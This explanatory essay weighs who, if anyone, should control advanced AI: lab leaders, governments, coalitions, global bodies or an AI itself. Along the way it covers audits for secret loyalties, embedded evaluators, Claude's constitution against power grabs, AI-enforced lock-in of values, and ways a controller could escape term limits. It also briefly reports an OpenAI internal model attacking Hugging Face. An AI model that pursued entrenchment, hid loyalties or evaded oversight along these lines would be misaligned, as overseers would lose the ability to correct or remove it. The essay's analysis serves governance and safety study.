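Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want labs to train their models to refuse to help with coups, including coups by the labs' own leaders. They also propose independent audits for secret loyalties, security that stops insiders from tampering with models, and sharing powerful systems among several institutions. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. Even powerful people have a reason to accept these safeguards now, because they can't be sure they would be the ones to win, but that reason gets weaker as one lab pulls ahead.

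Having several labs would help with some of these safeguards, since auditors could use one company's AI to examine another's. If a single actor controlled all advanced AI, auditors would have no comparable system from another developer to use.

### One secure ruler or AI for everyone

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, thinks people worry too much about a single ruler. In 2026 he debated the question with a writer known as cousin_it on the website LessWrong. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, and each revised his case roughly ten times to answer the other's.

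Herd argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that past rulers did terrible things largely because they feared losing power, wanted other people's land or labour, or acted on bad information. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, immensely rich and well advised, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost. The ruler would also have decades or centuries to reflect, and Herd expects most people to become kinder under these conditions. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%.

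He compares this with giving everyone AI that could take over the world. With so many people, somebody would probably use it, and the first to attack might win. Preventing that might require watching everybody, which would concentrate power in whoever did the watching. He therefore thinks one controller would be less risky. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer still, because one exceptionally bad person would be less likely to decide everything.

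The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that ordinary people could still benefit from AI under central control. For example, they could use it to develop new medicines, while restrictions stopped it from designing biological weapons.

Cousin_it replies that rulers usually treat people worse when the gap in power is wider, and gives Leopold as an example. Herd answers that Leopold wanted money from rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence would not need. But the early United States often had little need for Native Americans either, and it drove them from their land. A ruler who didn't need us might prefer to use the space for somebody else, or create new beings whose company they enjoyed more. A well-meaning ruler might impose a religion or ideology on everyone.

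Herd and Cousin_it also disagree about whether the ruler's AI would correct them. Herd expects an honest superintelligence to correct the ruler's mistakes, and thinks few people would deliberately ask it to flatter them. Cousin_it expects rulers to reject any AI that second-guesses them, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic not restrict the government's use of Claude. One commenter adds that a comfortable ruler might never want to examine their own values, and compares such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for.

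Bendahan and colleagues' experiment is slightly relevant here, because power made the leaders greedier even though they could divide the money as they liked. Herd could fairly reply that the leaders wanted the money, whereas his ruler would already have everything. Nobody has ever been in that position, so neither history nor experiments can test his theory directly, and he admits he is very uncertain.

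Even if Herd is right about most people, the exceptions matter a great deal. He estimates a 1 to 10% chance that the person most likely to gain control would be truly horrible, and he agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented among the powerful. The period of secure reflection would also begin only after someone had won the contest for control, and Herd thinks that contest brings out the worst in people.

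Cousin_it doubts that wide access would be so deadly, because other people's AI could find a cure for a virus someone made in a basement, and governments would have stronger systems than any amateur. Herd answers that defence would have to work against every kind of attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Pluralists face this problem with weapons that are easier to use than to stop.

Both would prefer to build no superintelligence, or one that acts on good values rather than one person's orders. Herd also favours wide access to weaker AI, and says a small ruling group would be much better if the public directed it. So even the defender of a single ruler treats one as a last resort. The debate is about two extremes and leaves room for a few licensed labs under outside supervision, provided the supervision works.

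### Boards and trusts

A lab's board is supposed to restrain its chief executive, but when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, he was back within five days. Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the plan Anthropic announced in September 2023, the trustees would choose a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority.

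The trustees can therefore replace directors who put profit ahead of safety without worrying about their own shares. But Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company described this as a failsafe in case the design turned out badly. It also means that shareholders could remove the check when it was most inconvenient to them, if enough of them agreed.

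The trustees would need to know what was happening inside the company, and so would OpenAI's directors. Outside assessors could tell them.

### Assessors inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to giving this access unilaterally. Altman soon promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

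Anthropic's arrangement with the evaluator METR began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company supplied six people from METR with equipment and office space. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic wrote that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

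OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
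|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed areas | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| **What the company can remove** | Some confidential information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information, and all results about internal-only models |
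| **Can the assessor reveal that redactions affected its findings?** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right to disclose redactions is valuable because a reader who knows that a company removed important evidence can at least trust the conclusion less. But the assessors at OpenAI face serious restrictions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

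In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, which would probably discourage someone who wanted to report an executive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

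Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can examine at least one internal-only model, but the public won't see the results. That is a large gap in what the public will know, because OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model the company never meant to release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, so the directors may learn about problems the public can't see.

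The redactions have already led to a dispute between Anthropic and the British Parliament. A House of Commons committee asked for the full version of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing information could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the full report, but not to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

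Byrne's request is a reasonable test. A confidential copy would carry some risk of a leak, but if elected representatives can't see the evidence even in private, the public has to rely on METR's judgement and on the company's choice of METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI labs. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties have not kept METR quiet, since it has still published findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government supervisor, a lab can end a voluntary arrangement. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that in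 September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing.

The assessors at OpenAI are also mainly assigned to check whether the models misbehave and whether the company would notice, which is different from checking whether its leaders are using obedient models to gain power. The audit for secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose would have to treat the people in charge as suspects.

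### A constitution written by the company

Anthropic also tries to build a check into the AI itself. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The January 2026 version instructs Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes this passage and calls the document the most sophisticated of its kind.

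Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It reasons that such seizures have always needed many people's cooperation, and that replacing those people with AI could remove this check. To judge whether power is legitimate, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

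Claude's refusal to help with a coup could be an obstacle to a rogue employee who secretly asked for its help. The employee would have to persuade, replace or retrain Claude, and each of these might attract attention. The refusal would be less of an obstacle to Anthropic's leaders, because the constitution also tells Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. If Anthropic's official processes engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but it should not deceive anyone, sabotage the company's work or resist retraining. The leaders could therefore respond to a refusal by training a model that didn't refuse.

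An AI that fought its developers whenever it judged them illegitimate would be extremely dangerous if its judgement was wrong. So Anthropic would rather have a model that people can correct, even though this might also let the wrong people change it.

The constitution is also limited in scope. It covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it. The company acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

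Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic doesn't specify who is in charge of changing the constitution or who must approve a change. He thinks it is too early to make amendments difficult, because the company still has a lot to learn. That is sensible for most of the text, but the rule against helping Anthropic seize power is different, because the people it is supposed to restrain have the most reason to weaken it.

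Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as an alignment tool, not a binding statement of the company's beliefs or a source of legal liability. A Lawfare article similarly argues that the real power lies with the corporation that builds and configures the model. Publishing the constitution makes it easier for employees and outsiders to object if Anthropic breaks it, but they would first have to learn of the violation.

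A government could turn the promise into law by requiring the rule in every powerful model, including internal ones, and requiring any change to it to be made public. Inspectors would need to test the models and examine how the lab had trained them, and somebody outside the lab would need the power to shut down a model that failed. METR's team at Anthropic and the assessors at OpenAI can report a problem, but they can't order either company to stop.

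## Whether a bad controller could ever be replaced

If nobody can order a controller to stop, people have to wait for something else to end its rule. Dictators have always lost power eventually, even if only by dying. But advanced AI might protect a controller from everything that has ended dictators' rule in the past.

### How dictatorships have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan studies the worst regimes of the twentieth century in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He borrows from George Orwell's novel *1984* a list of four ways a ruling group can fall: foreigners conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group emerges, or the rulers lose the will to govern.

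Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after twelve years. Caplan thinks Hitler would otherwise have ruled for life, because he faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their successors soon relaxed the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Gorbachev's reforms went further than anyone had planned, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

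Revolts usually need help from inside the regime. In December 1989, Romania's army changed sides during protests against Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he was dead within ten days of the first demonstrations.

Economic failure does not reliably bring down a bad regime. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Poverty contributed to reform only indirectly, because later leaders saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this comparison by isolating itself, but it then learns less from abroad and may become weak enough for its neighbours to remove. That can take a long time, as in North Korea, which one family has ruled since 1948.

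Caplan therefore fears a world government most, since it would have no freer neighbours. He guesses there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His guess drops to 0.1% if the number of countries never decreases, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He expects any world government to begin democratically and then perhaps decay. When Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI could let one country subjugate the rest, Caplan replied that modern communications would probably stop that country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough.

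### What AI could change

Death would no longer guarantee a change of ruler. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then fill the Politburo, the police and the army. Medicine that stopped ageing would also remove the problem of succession.

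Selectorate theory suggests that a ruler with AI soldiers and officials would have fewer people to fear inside the regime. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with oil-rich states that live on exports, which already depend less on taxpayers and tend to give them less say. If AI did most of the work, a government could similarly live on its profits.

AI could also detect a revolt and break it up before it grew. Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make regimes last longer, since Soviet leaders after Stalin kept their country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could find secret sceptics within the ruling party, such as a future Gorbachev. MacAskill suggests that rulers could design new AI citizens, and perhaps even children, to support the regime, and would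 then hardly need to watch them.

AI planners might prevent economic collapse. Even if the economy stagnated, a world ruler would have no rivals to fall behind and would face no foreign pressure. Bostrom was thinking of such technologies, including mind control, when he wrote that a singleton "might be perpetually stable".

### How to preserve a set of values for millions of years

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It would work roughly as follows:

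1. The founders record their values as data. A written constitution is ambiguous, so they might instead store an AI that understands what they meant, or even digital copies of their own minds.
2. They keep copies in many places and regularly compare them to repair any damage.
3. They give AI systems the job of enforcing these values. The enforcers don't age, and each new one can start as an exact copy of the last.
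4. Enforcers that learn from experience may drift, so the institution reloads the original AI to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Engineers already do the second step routinely. Suppose an archive keeps three copies of a file, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a particular binary digit wrong before the next check. If the archive accepts the majority's version, the chance that the digit is wrong is about three in a million. With seven copies, it is about one in 30 billion.

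The other steps depend on bigger assumptions. The founders must know how to align an AGI, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If they fail, the institution may preserve goals they never intended. Error correction also can't repair a flaw in the original, because every copy has it, and a trick that fools one enforcer may fool them all. The founders could use several different designs, but these would sometimes disagree.

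An AI trained today might also have no sensible answer to new questions, such as whether a thousand copies of one mind should get a thousand votes. The institution could let its AI learn enough to answer, but the AI's values may change in the process. If the institution keeps restoring the original instead, the AI may apply old rules where they don't make sense.

The institution must also be strong enough to defeat every challenger. It need not rule the whole world. Two powers could set up AI systems to enforce a permanent treaty between them, if each could verify what the other's AI would do. Finally, the people in charge must want to keep things as they are. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power, but he thinks one who never had to face opposing arguments would be less likely to reconsider.

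### A ruler, an institution or a set of values

"Lock-in" can refer to several things, and a change in one may leave the others untouched.

| What lasts | Example | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| **A ruler** | A dictator who never ages | The ruler's opinions, and so the laws |
| **An institution** | A world council whose powers AI systems protect | Its members and many of its policies |
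| **Values** | A moral code that each generation designs the next to accept | Rulers and forms of government |

MacAskill thinks the survival of values matters much more than the survival of a particular ruler or regime. Replacing a dictator would achieve little if every possible successor wanted the same things.

A kind controller could therefore make a mistake as permanent as a tyrant's. It might abolish poverty and war, then instruct its AI enforcers to protect all human beings forever. That rule would leave out digital minds, even if they can suffer, and the enforcers would make the omission permanent. Unlike people under a tyrant, who know that something is wrong, the citizens might be happy and see no reason to change it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if most people want it.

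Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), another of MacAskill's essays, points out that many past utopias now look dystopian. MacAskill expects ours to look just as bad to wiser descendants. He would aim for a society that is safe and rich and can still choose among many futures. He also wants it to be hard to overturn, so even this plan needs a little lock-in.

### Extinction and competition can be permanent too

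Defenders of a single controller can reply that extinction is also permanent. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without drastic action. But he warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

MacAskill questions whether human extinction would end civilisation permanently. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens about a 50% chance of settling this part of the universe. Together these guesses leave at most a 25% chance that it stays empty. Neither outcome would help people alive today. The estimates matter mainly to people who justify a controller by the value of the very distant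 future, because a bad controller could ruin that future too.

If a controller turns out to be bad, the world may never be able to divide power again. That is a reason to wait, since a divided world can still create a controller later if it survives. The strength of this reason depends on how likely a divided world is to survive the delay.

Kulveit and colleagues give defenders a better reply. They argue that competition could permanently disempower humanity even if no AI or person seized control. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions will lose to companies that let faster and cheaper AI decide, and governments will face similar pressure from their rivals. As people stop earning wages, they also lose influence as workers, consumers and taxpayers. Companies that profit from the change can spend money to weaken any law that might slow it.

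At first people might be richer than ever but have less say. Eventually AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, until some people could no longer afford to live. Aligning each AI with its owner's wishes would not prevent this, because the owners would still be competing. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because millions of people losing their jobs might vote to slow AI down while their votes still counted.

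A singleton could end the competition by banning everyone from handing certain decisions to AI. But a singleton that ran on AI would need its citizens no more than the competing states did, so its citizens would have just as little leverage. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a good argument for common rules but not for giving a single actor the power to ignore people.

### Could a controller's power expire?

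The remaining reply is that a controller could hold power only until the world agreed on something better. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force and not of right". A time limit can also help an arrangement win support, as it did for Intelsat's interim agreement. MacAskill presents these ideas as preliminary and would prefer that no single country dominate in the first place.

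James Madison replied to Jefferson that if a government lapsed unless renewed, the country might be left with no government. Such a gap would be especially dangerous with advanced AI. If the controller's systems were all that kept others from building a dangerous AI, switching them off when the controller's term ended would leave everyone unprotected. A workable plan needs a successor ready to take over, and a rule for who gets power if nobody agrees on a successor. Otherwise the controller can stay in power by preventing an agreement.

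A written term limit does not remove a leader by itself. Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020) that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their final term since 2000 tried to stay. Widespread public resistance usually stopped the attempts that failed, and courts rarely did. One reader of Caplan's 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter argued that a well-designed world constitution could restrain a despot, who would also have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another replied that governments already ignore constitutions.

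Even a short term may be long enough for a controller to escape the limit. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If each term were twice as long as the last, the government would have ruled for 1,270 years by the end of the seventh. He also suggests measuring a term by the computation used instead of by the calendar. If a controller's AI thought 50 times as fast as a person, a five-year term would give it the equivalent of 250 years to find a way around the rules.

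Courts or foreign governments might make the date binding by ordering the controller to leave, though they would need armies, chip factories or powerful AI of their own to enforce the order. But a controller they could force out would not be a singleton. Their leverage might also shrink every year, for example as the controller learned to make its own chips. The date would therefore have to arrive while outsiders could still enforce it, perhaps before the controller had finished the work that was supposed to justify its power.

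Split keys, like those in Bostrom's investment model and Buterin's emergency pause, could also enforce the end date. Suppose the controller's AI keeps running only if at least six of nine countries renew their approval, so any four could end its rule by doing nothing. If each country independently had a 50% chance of giving in to bribes or threats when the term ended, the controller would get six approvals 25% of the time. If it could raise that chance to 80%, it would succeed 91% of the time. As with Buterin's pause, the controller could also avoid the keys by using chips that don't require them.

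The founders could instead instruct the AI systems to transfer power when the controller's term ends. The methods in *AGI and Lock-In* could preserve that instruction just as well as an instruction to keep the controller in power. The controller's AI soldiers and officials would then obey its successor instead.

This would work only if the controller couldn't retrain the AI first. Forethought warns that a chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the company's board, and might treat an inconvenient instruction the same way. Outsiders would have to check that the AI had no secret loyalty to the controller and approve every later change to it. They would also need enough power to insist on both, at least until the AI was in place. If nobody could change the AI after that, the founders would have locked in the handover, along with any mistake about who should receive the power.

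## The candidate controllers compared

A bad controller is easier to stop if somebody can vote against it, withhold a key or switch off its data centres. The candidates differ a lot in how easily they could be stopped and in how soon they could take on the role. Italicised entries in the table rest on judgement. The lab column is based on Anthropic, the government column on the United States, and the coalition column on Forethought's draft treaty.

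| | A lab's leadership | One national government | A coalition of democracies | A global body | An AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Could it be in place in time?** | It already exists, *but may never get far enough ahead* | *Probably, since it can take over a lab* | *Perhaps, if a frightening advance speeds up the talks* | *Unlikely* | *Only after somebody solves alignment* |
| **How many people does it answer to?** | Seven founders, a few trustees and the other shareholders | About 340 million | Nearly 800 million | About 8 billion, many through governments they didn't elect | *Everyone if it works, otherwise whoever wrote its instructions* |
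| **Who can overrule or remove it?** | Its directors, its trustees and its government | Voters, courts and the legislature | The other members, *if their kill switches work* | Member states, *unless a veto blocks them* | *Its makers at first, later perhaps nobody* |
| **How do errors get caught?** | Staff, outside assessors and rival labs | Press, courts and legislature, *if the project isn't secret* | Each member's own experts | Inspectors and member states, *probably slowly* | *Its own checks, which may share its flaws* |
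| **Can the arrangement be undone?** | *Yes, while its government is stronger* | *Yes, while elections still count* | *Yes, if the other members still have leverage when the interim term ends* | *Yes, if members keep the means to leave* | *Only if it obeys an instruction to hand over power* |
| **How would excluded actors respond?** | *Its government takes it over, or other states sabotage it* | *Rivals race, steal or attack, and allies withhold chip-making machines* | *Rivals still race or steal, but more countries want to join* | *Few states stay out, but some cheat* | *States that distrust its makers try to stop them first* |

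These entries describe each candidate before it becomes a singleton. After that, no outsider could remove it, although people inside might still be able to vote out its leaders.

### The less obvious entries

The entries on timing are guesses, but there is some evidence for them. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* estimates that Bostrom's investment model would take months to set up, while a Manhattan Project, a CERN for AGI or an Intelsat for AGI would take years. Even Intelsat's interim agreement took two years. A national Manhattan Project would probably be the fastest of these three, because only one government has to agree to it.

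A global body would need more signatures and more trust. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan to speed up the negotiations. Once AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call other countries together to draft treaties. Negotiators would need to have most of the text ready beforehand because a month is so short.

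A lab's leaders answer to very few people. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026 and that its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of those four seats was empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

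A board committee can also reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let the company's staff decide, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which cited TechCrunch. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, would sit on the nominating committee. OpenAI's staff helped return Altman to his job in 2023, so a staff vote may protect a lab's leaders more than it restrains them.

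OpenAI's foundation has a stronger legal position. Bracy (2026) writes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation holds a special share that lets it control the company's board even if it sells its 26% stake. But according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a site run by critics of the company, only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. One of the two is Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who disputed Yudkowsky's case for pivotal acts.

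A national government answers to many more people, but a secret government project might not, because voters can't punish mistakes they don't know about. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

Excluded countries could do more about AGI than they could about satellites. Forethought says that European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat, but realised that they lacked the technology. The Soviet Union launched a rival in 1971, but it stayed small and did little harm. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists threats that American allies could make to persuade the United States to share control of AGI, including refusing to supply chip-making machines, selling them to China or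 forbidding their citizens to work on American projects. It adds that some countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Such threats could produce a coalition, but they could also start a war if the United States refused.

A global body would be the most representative human-run candidate, but *Open global investment comparisons and critique* rates a CERN for AGI as "high" on concentration of power, the same as a Manhattan Project. That is reasonable if the rating measures how much power one organisation holds, rather than how many people can vote on how it uses that power. Even a body that answers to 8 billion people could make a mistake on their behalf.

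### How good a controller would have to be

A rough calculation can show how much risk of bad rule would be worth accepting. The inputs are illustrative because nobody knows the real probabilities.

Suppose a good future is worth 1, and catastrophe and permanent bad rule are each worth 0. If divided control has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, its expected value is 0.80. Suppose a single controller would cut that chance to 5%, but has a chance *q* of leading to permanent bad rule if the world survives. Its expected value is 0.95 × (1 − *q*), which is higher than 0.80 only if *q* is below about 16%. That chance has to include a cruel successor and a well-meant mistake that becomes permanent, as well as deliberate abuse.

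A divided world that survives might still be worse than the ideal, for example because its members waste resources on rivalry. If such a world is worth 0.9, the expected value of divided control falls to 0.72 and the threshold rises to about 24%.

Trying to take control can also cause a catastrophe, by starting a war or rushing an unsafe AI into use. If the attempt adds a separate 5% risk, the controller's expected value becomes 0.95 × 0.95 × (1 − *q*), and the first threshold falls from 16% to 11%.

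| Extra risk of catastrophe from the attempt | Threshold if a surviving divided world is worth 1 | Threshold if it is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 24% |
| 5% | 11% | 20% |
| 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 20% | Not worth trying, even with a perfect controller | 5% |

An attempt might also fail and speed up the race. If failure raises the risk under divided control from 20% to 25%, a project with an even chance of success needs a *q* below about 11% to reduce the overall risk. If the chance of success is one in four, even a perfect controller would only keep the risk at 20%.

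People who are more pessimistic about divided control will get a higher threshold. If divided control carries a 50% risk of catastrophe and a controller would still cut that to 5%, the threshold is 47%. But someone who expects catastrophe because alignment is hard should also doubt that a controller could make AI safe. If the controller cut the risk only to 45%, the threshold would be 9%. The original 16% threshold falls to 8% if permanent bad rule is as much worse than extinction as a good future is better than extinction.

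### What each candidate would have to show

A lab has the hardest case to make. An 8% chance that its leader is malevolent, plus an 8% chance that power corrupts a leader who isn't, gives a combined risk of about 15%. That leaves almost no room for the risk of bad successors or permanent mistakes. The lab would also have to show that it was likely to win and that trying to win would not make the race much more dangerous. It could lower its chance of going bad by letting outsiders replace its leaders after it won, but those outsiders would then have the final say. No lab has published evidence that comes close to meeting these conditions.

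Anthropic has a legal duty to consider the public benefit, but experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. The duty therefore wouldn't settle whether Anthropic should control advanced AI.

A coalition would have to show that its members could stop the strongest one. If, as before, there is a 39% chance that at least one American government within 48 years would abuse its lead, the other members' safeguards would need to stop about 60% of those abuses to bring the risk below 16%, and about 70% to bring it below 11%. Forethought argues that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want this than a leader chosen at random. That helps only if the median leader can decide what the coalition does. The draft treaty gives the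 United States a majority, so the case for a coalition depends heavily on the kill switches and on the encrypted model weights, which nobody could use unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The members would need to test both, and to convince Washington that they would use them against an ally that protects them.

The main problem for a global body is getting started. Suppose half of the 20% risk under divided control comes while governments are still negotiating. Even if the body then cuts the remaining risk to 5%, its chance of going bad must be below about 6% for it to be safer than divided control. Its supporters would need a draft that the major powers were ready to sign, inspections that worked, and a way to act when a powerful member objected. Forethought thinks a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than its coalition but less feasible, and more likely to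 get stuck in the Security Council. A deadlocked body wouldn't cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%, even if it never abused its power.

Supporters of an AI controller would have to show that it was aligned before anyone gave it power. There is no accepted way to show this for a superintelligence, so any figure for its chance of going bad would be little more than a guess.

### Mixed designs

If inspections and shared limits cut the risk of catastrophe under divided control from 20% to 10%, the threshold for a single controller falls from 16% to about 5%. Several proposals try to reduce that risk by centralising only the most dangerous part of AI development.

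In their Forethought post, Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that does only *pre-training* and safety testing. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. The project would share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. In one version, discussed in the comments under the post, more than five companies would do this. Western developers would no longer race to train the biggest model, and the project could not charge monopoly prices or use its profits to lobby politicians.

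This would divide the profits and most of the uses of AI, but not the ability to build it. The project would still need AI to help with its own research, so an intelligence explosion could happen inside it while the companies sold older models. A secret loyalty added during pre-training might also pass to every company's product, and the companies would have no independently trained model of similar strength to help them find it.

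Another option is to keep several projects but require a central body to approve each large increase in capability. Under Forethought's post, one commenter objected that every additional project is another draw from Bostrom's urn, and that one misaligned AI could be enough to destroy humanity. A co-author replied that one success might also be enough, because a responsible lab could share a solution to alignment or produce such clear evidence of danger that everyone else had to respond. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

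The next table shows why this disagreement matters so much. It assumes that each project independently has a 40% chance of solving alignment.

| Projects | At least one solves alignment | At least one fails to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 84% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% |

Five projects are much better than one if a single success can protect everyone, but much worse if a single failure can kill everyone. The post's author thought the chance of a success mattered more at the time, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. They later guessed that two projects were probably better than either one or six. A central body could use the same reasoning to approve many projects while their models were weak and very few once the models became dangerous. The commenter thought regulation this strict amounted to centralisation. The author disagreed, because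 a regulator can refuse a training run without owning the AI.

A narrower monopoly would cover only certain kinds of model. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes that only an international project be allowed to carry out very large training runs meant to automate AI research or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build advanced AI for other purposes, such as cancer screening, forecasting or negotiating treaties. Excluded countries would have less reason to race, because they could still get most of the benefits.

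Only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs, so inspectors could test each model several times during training, or even work inside the company. Forethought thinks companies would have little reason to cheat, since they could make large profits legally and cheating could lead to prison if whistleblowers exposed it. It also argues that the law doesn't have to define every forbidden ability precisely, just as laws against financial fraud don't describe every possible fraud.

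But a reader of the proposal doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that does AI research. Doing so is even harder now that AI companies use their general-purpose models to write most of their code. A ban on models that help with AI research would cover the companies' main products, and a weaker rule might let an intelligence explosion begin outside the project. Companies might also adapt a permitted model for forbidden research, so inspectors would have to watch how companies used their models as well as how they trained them.
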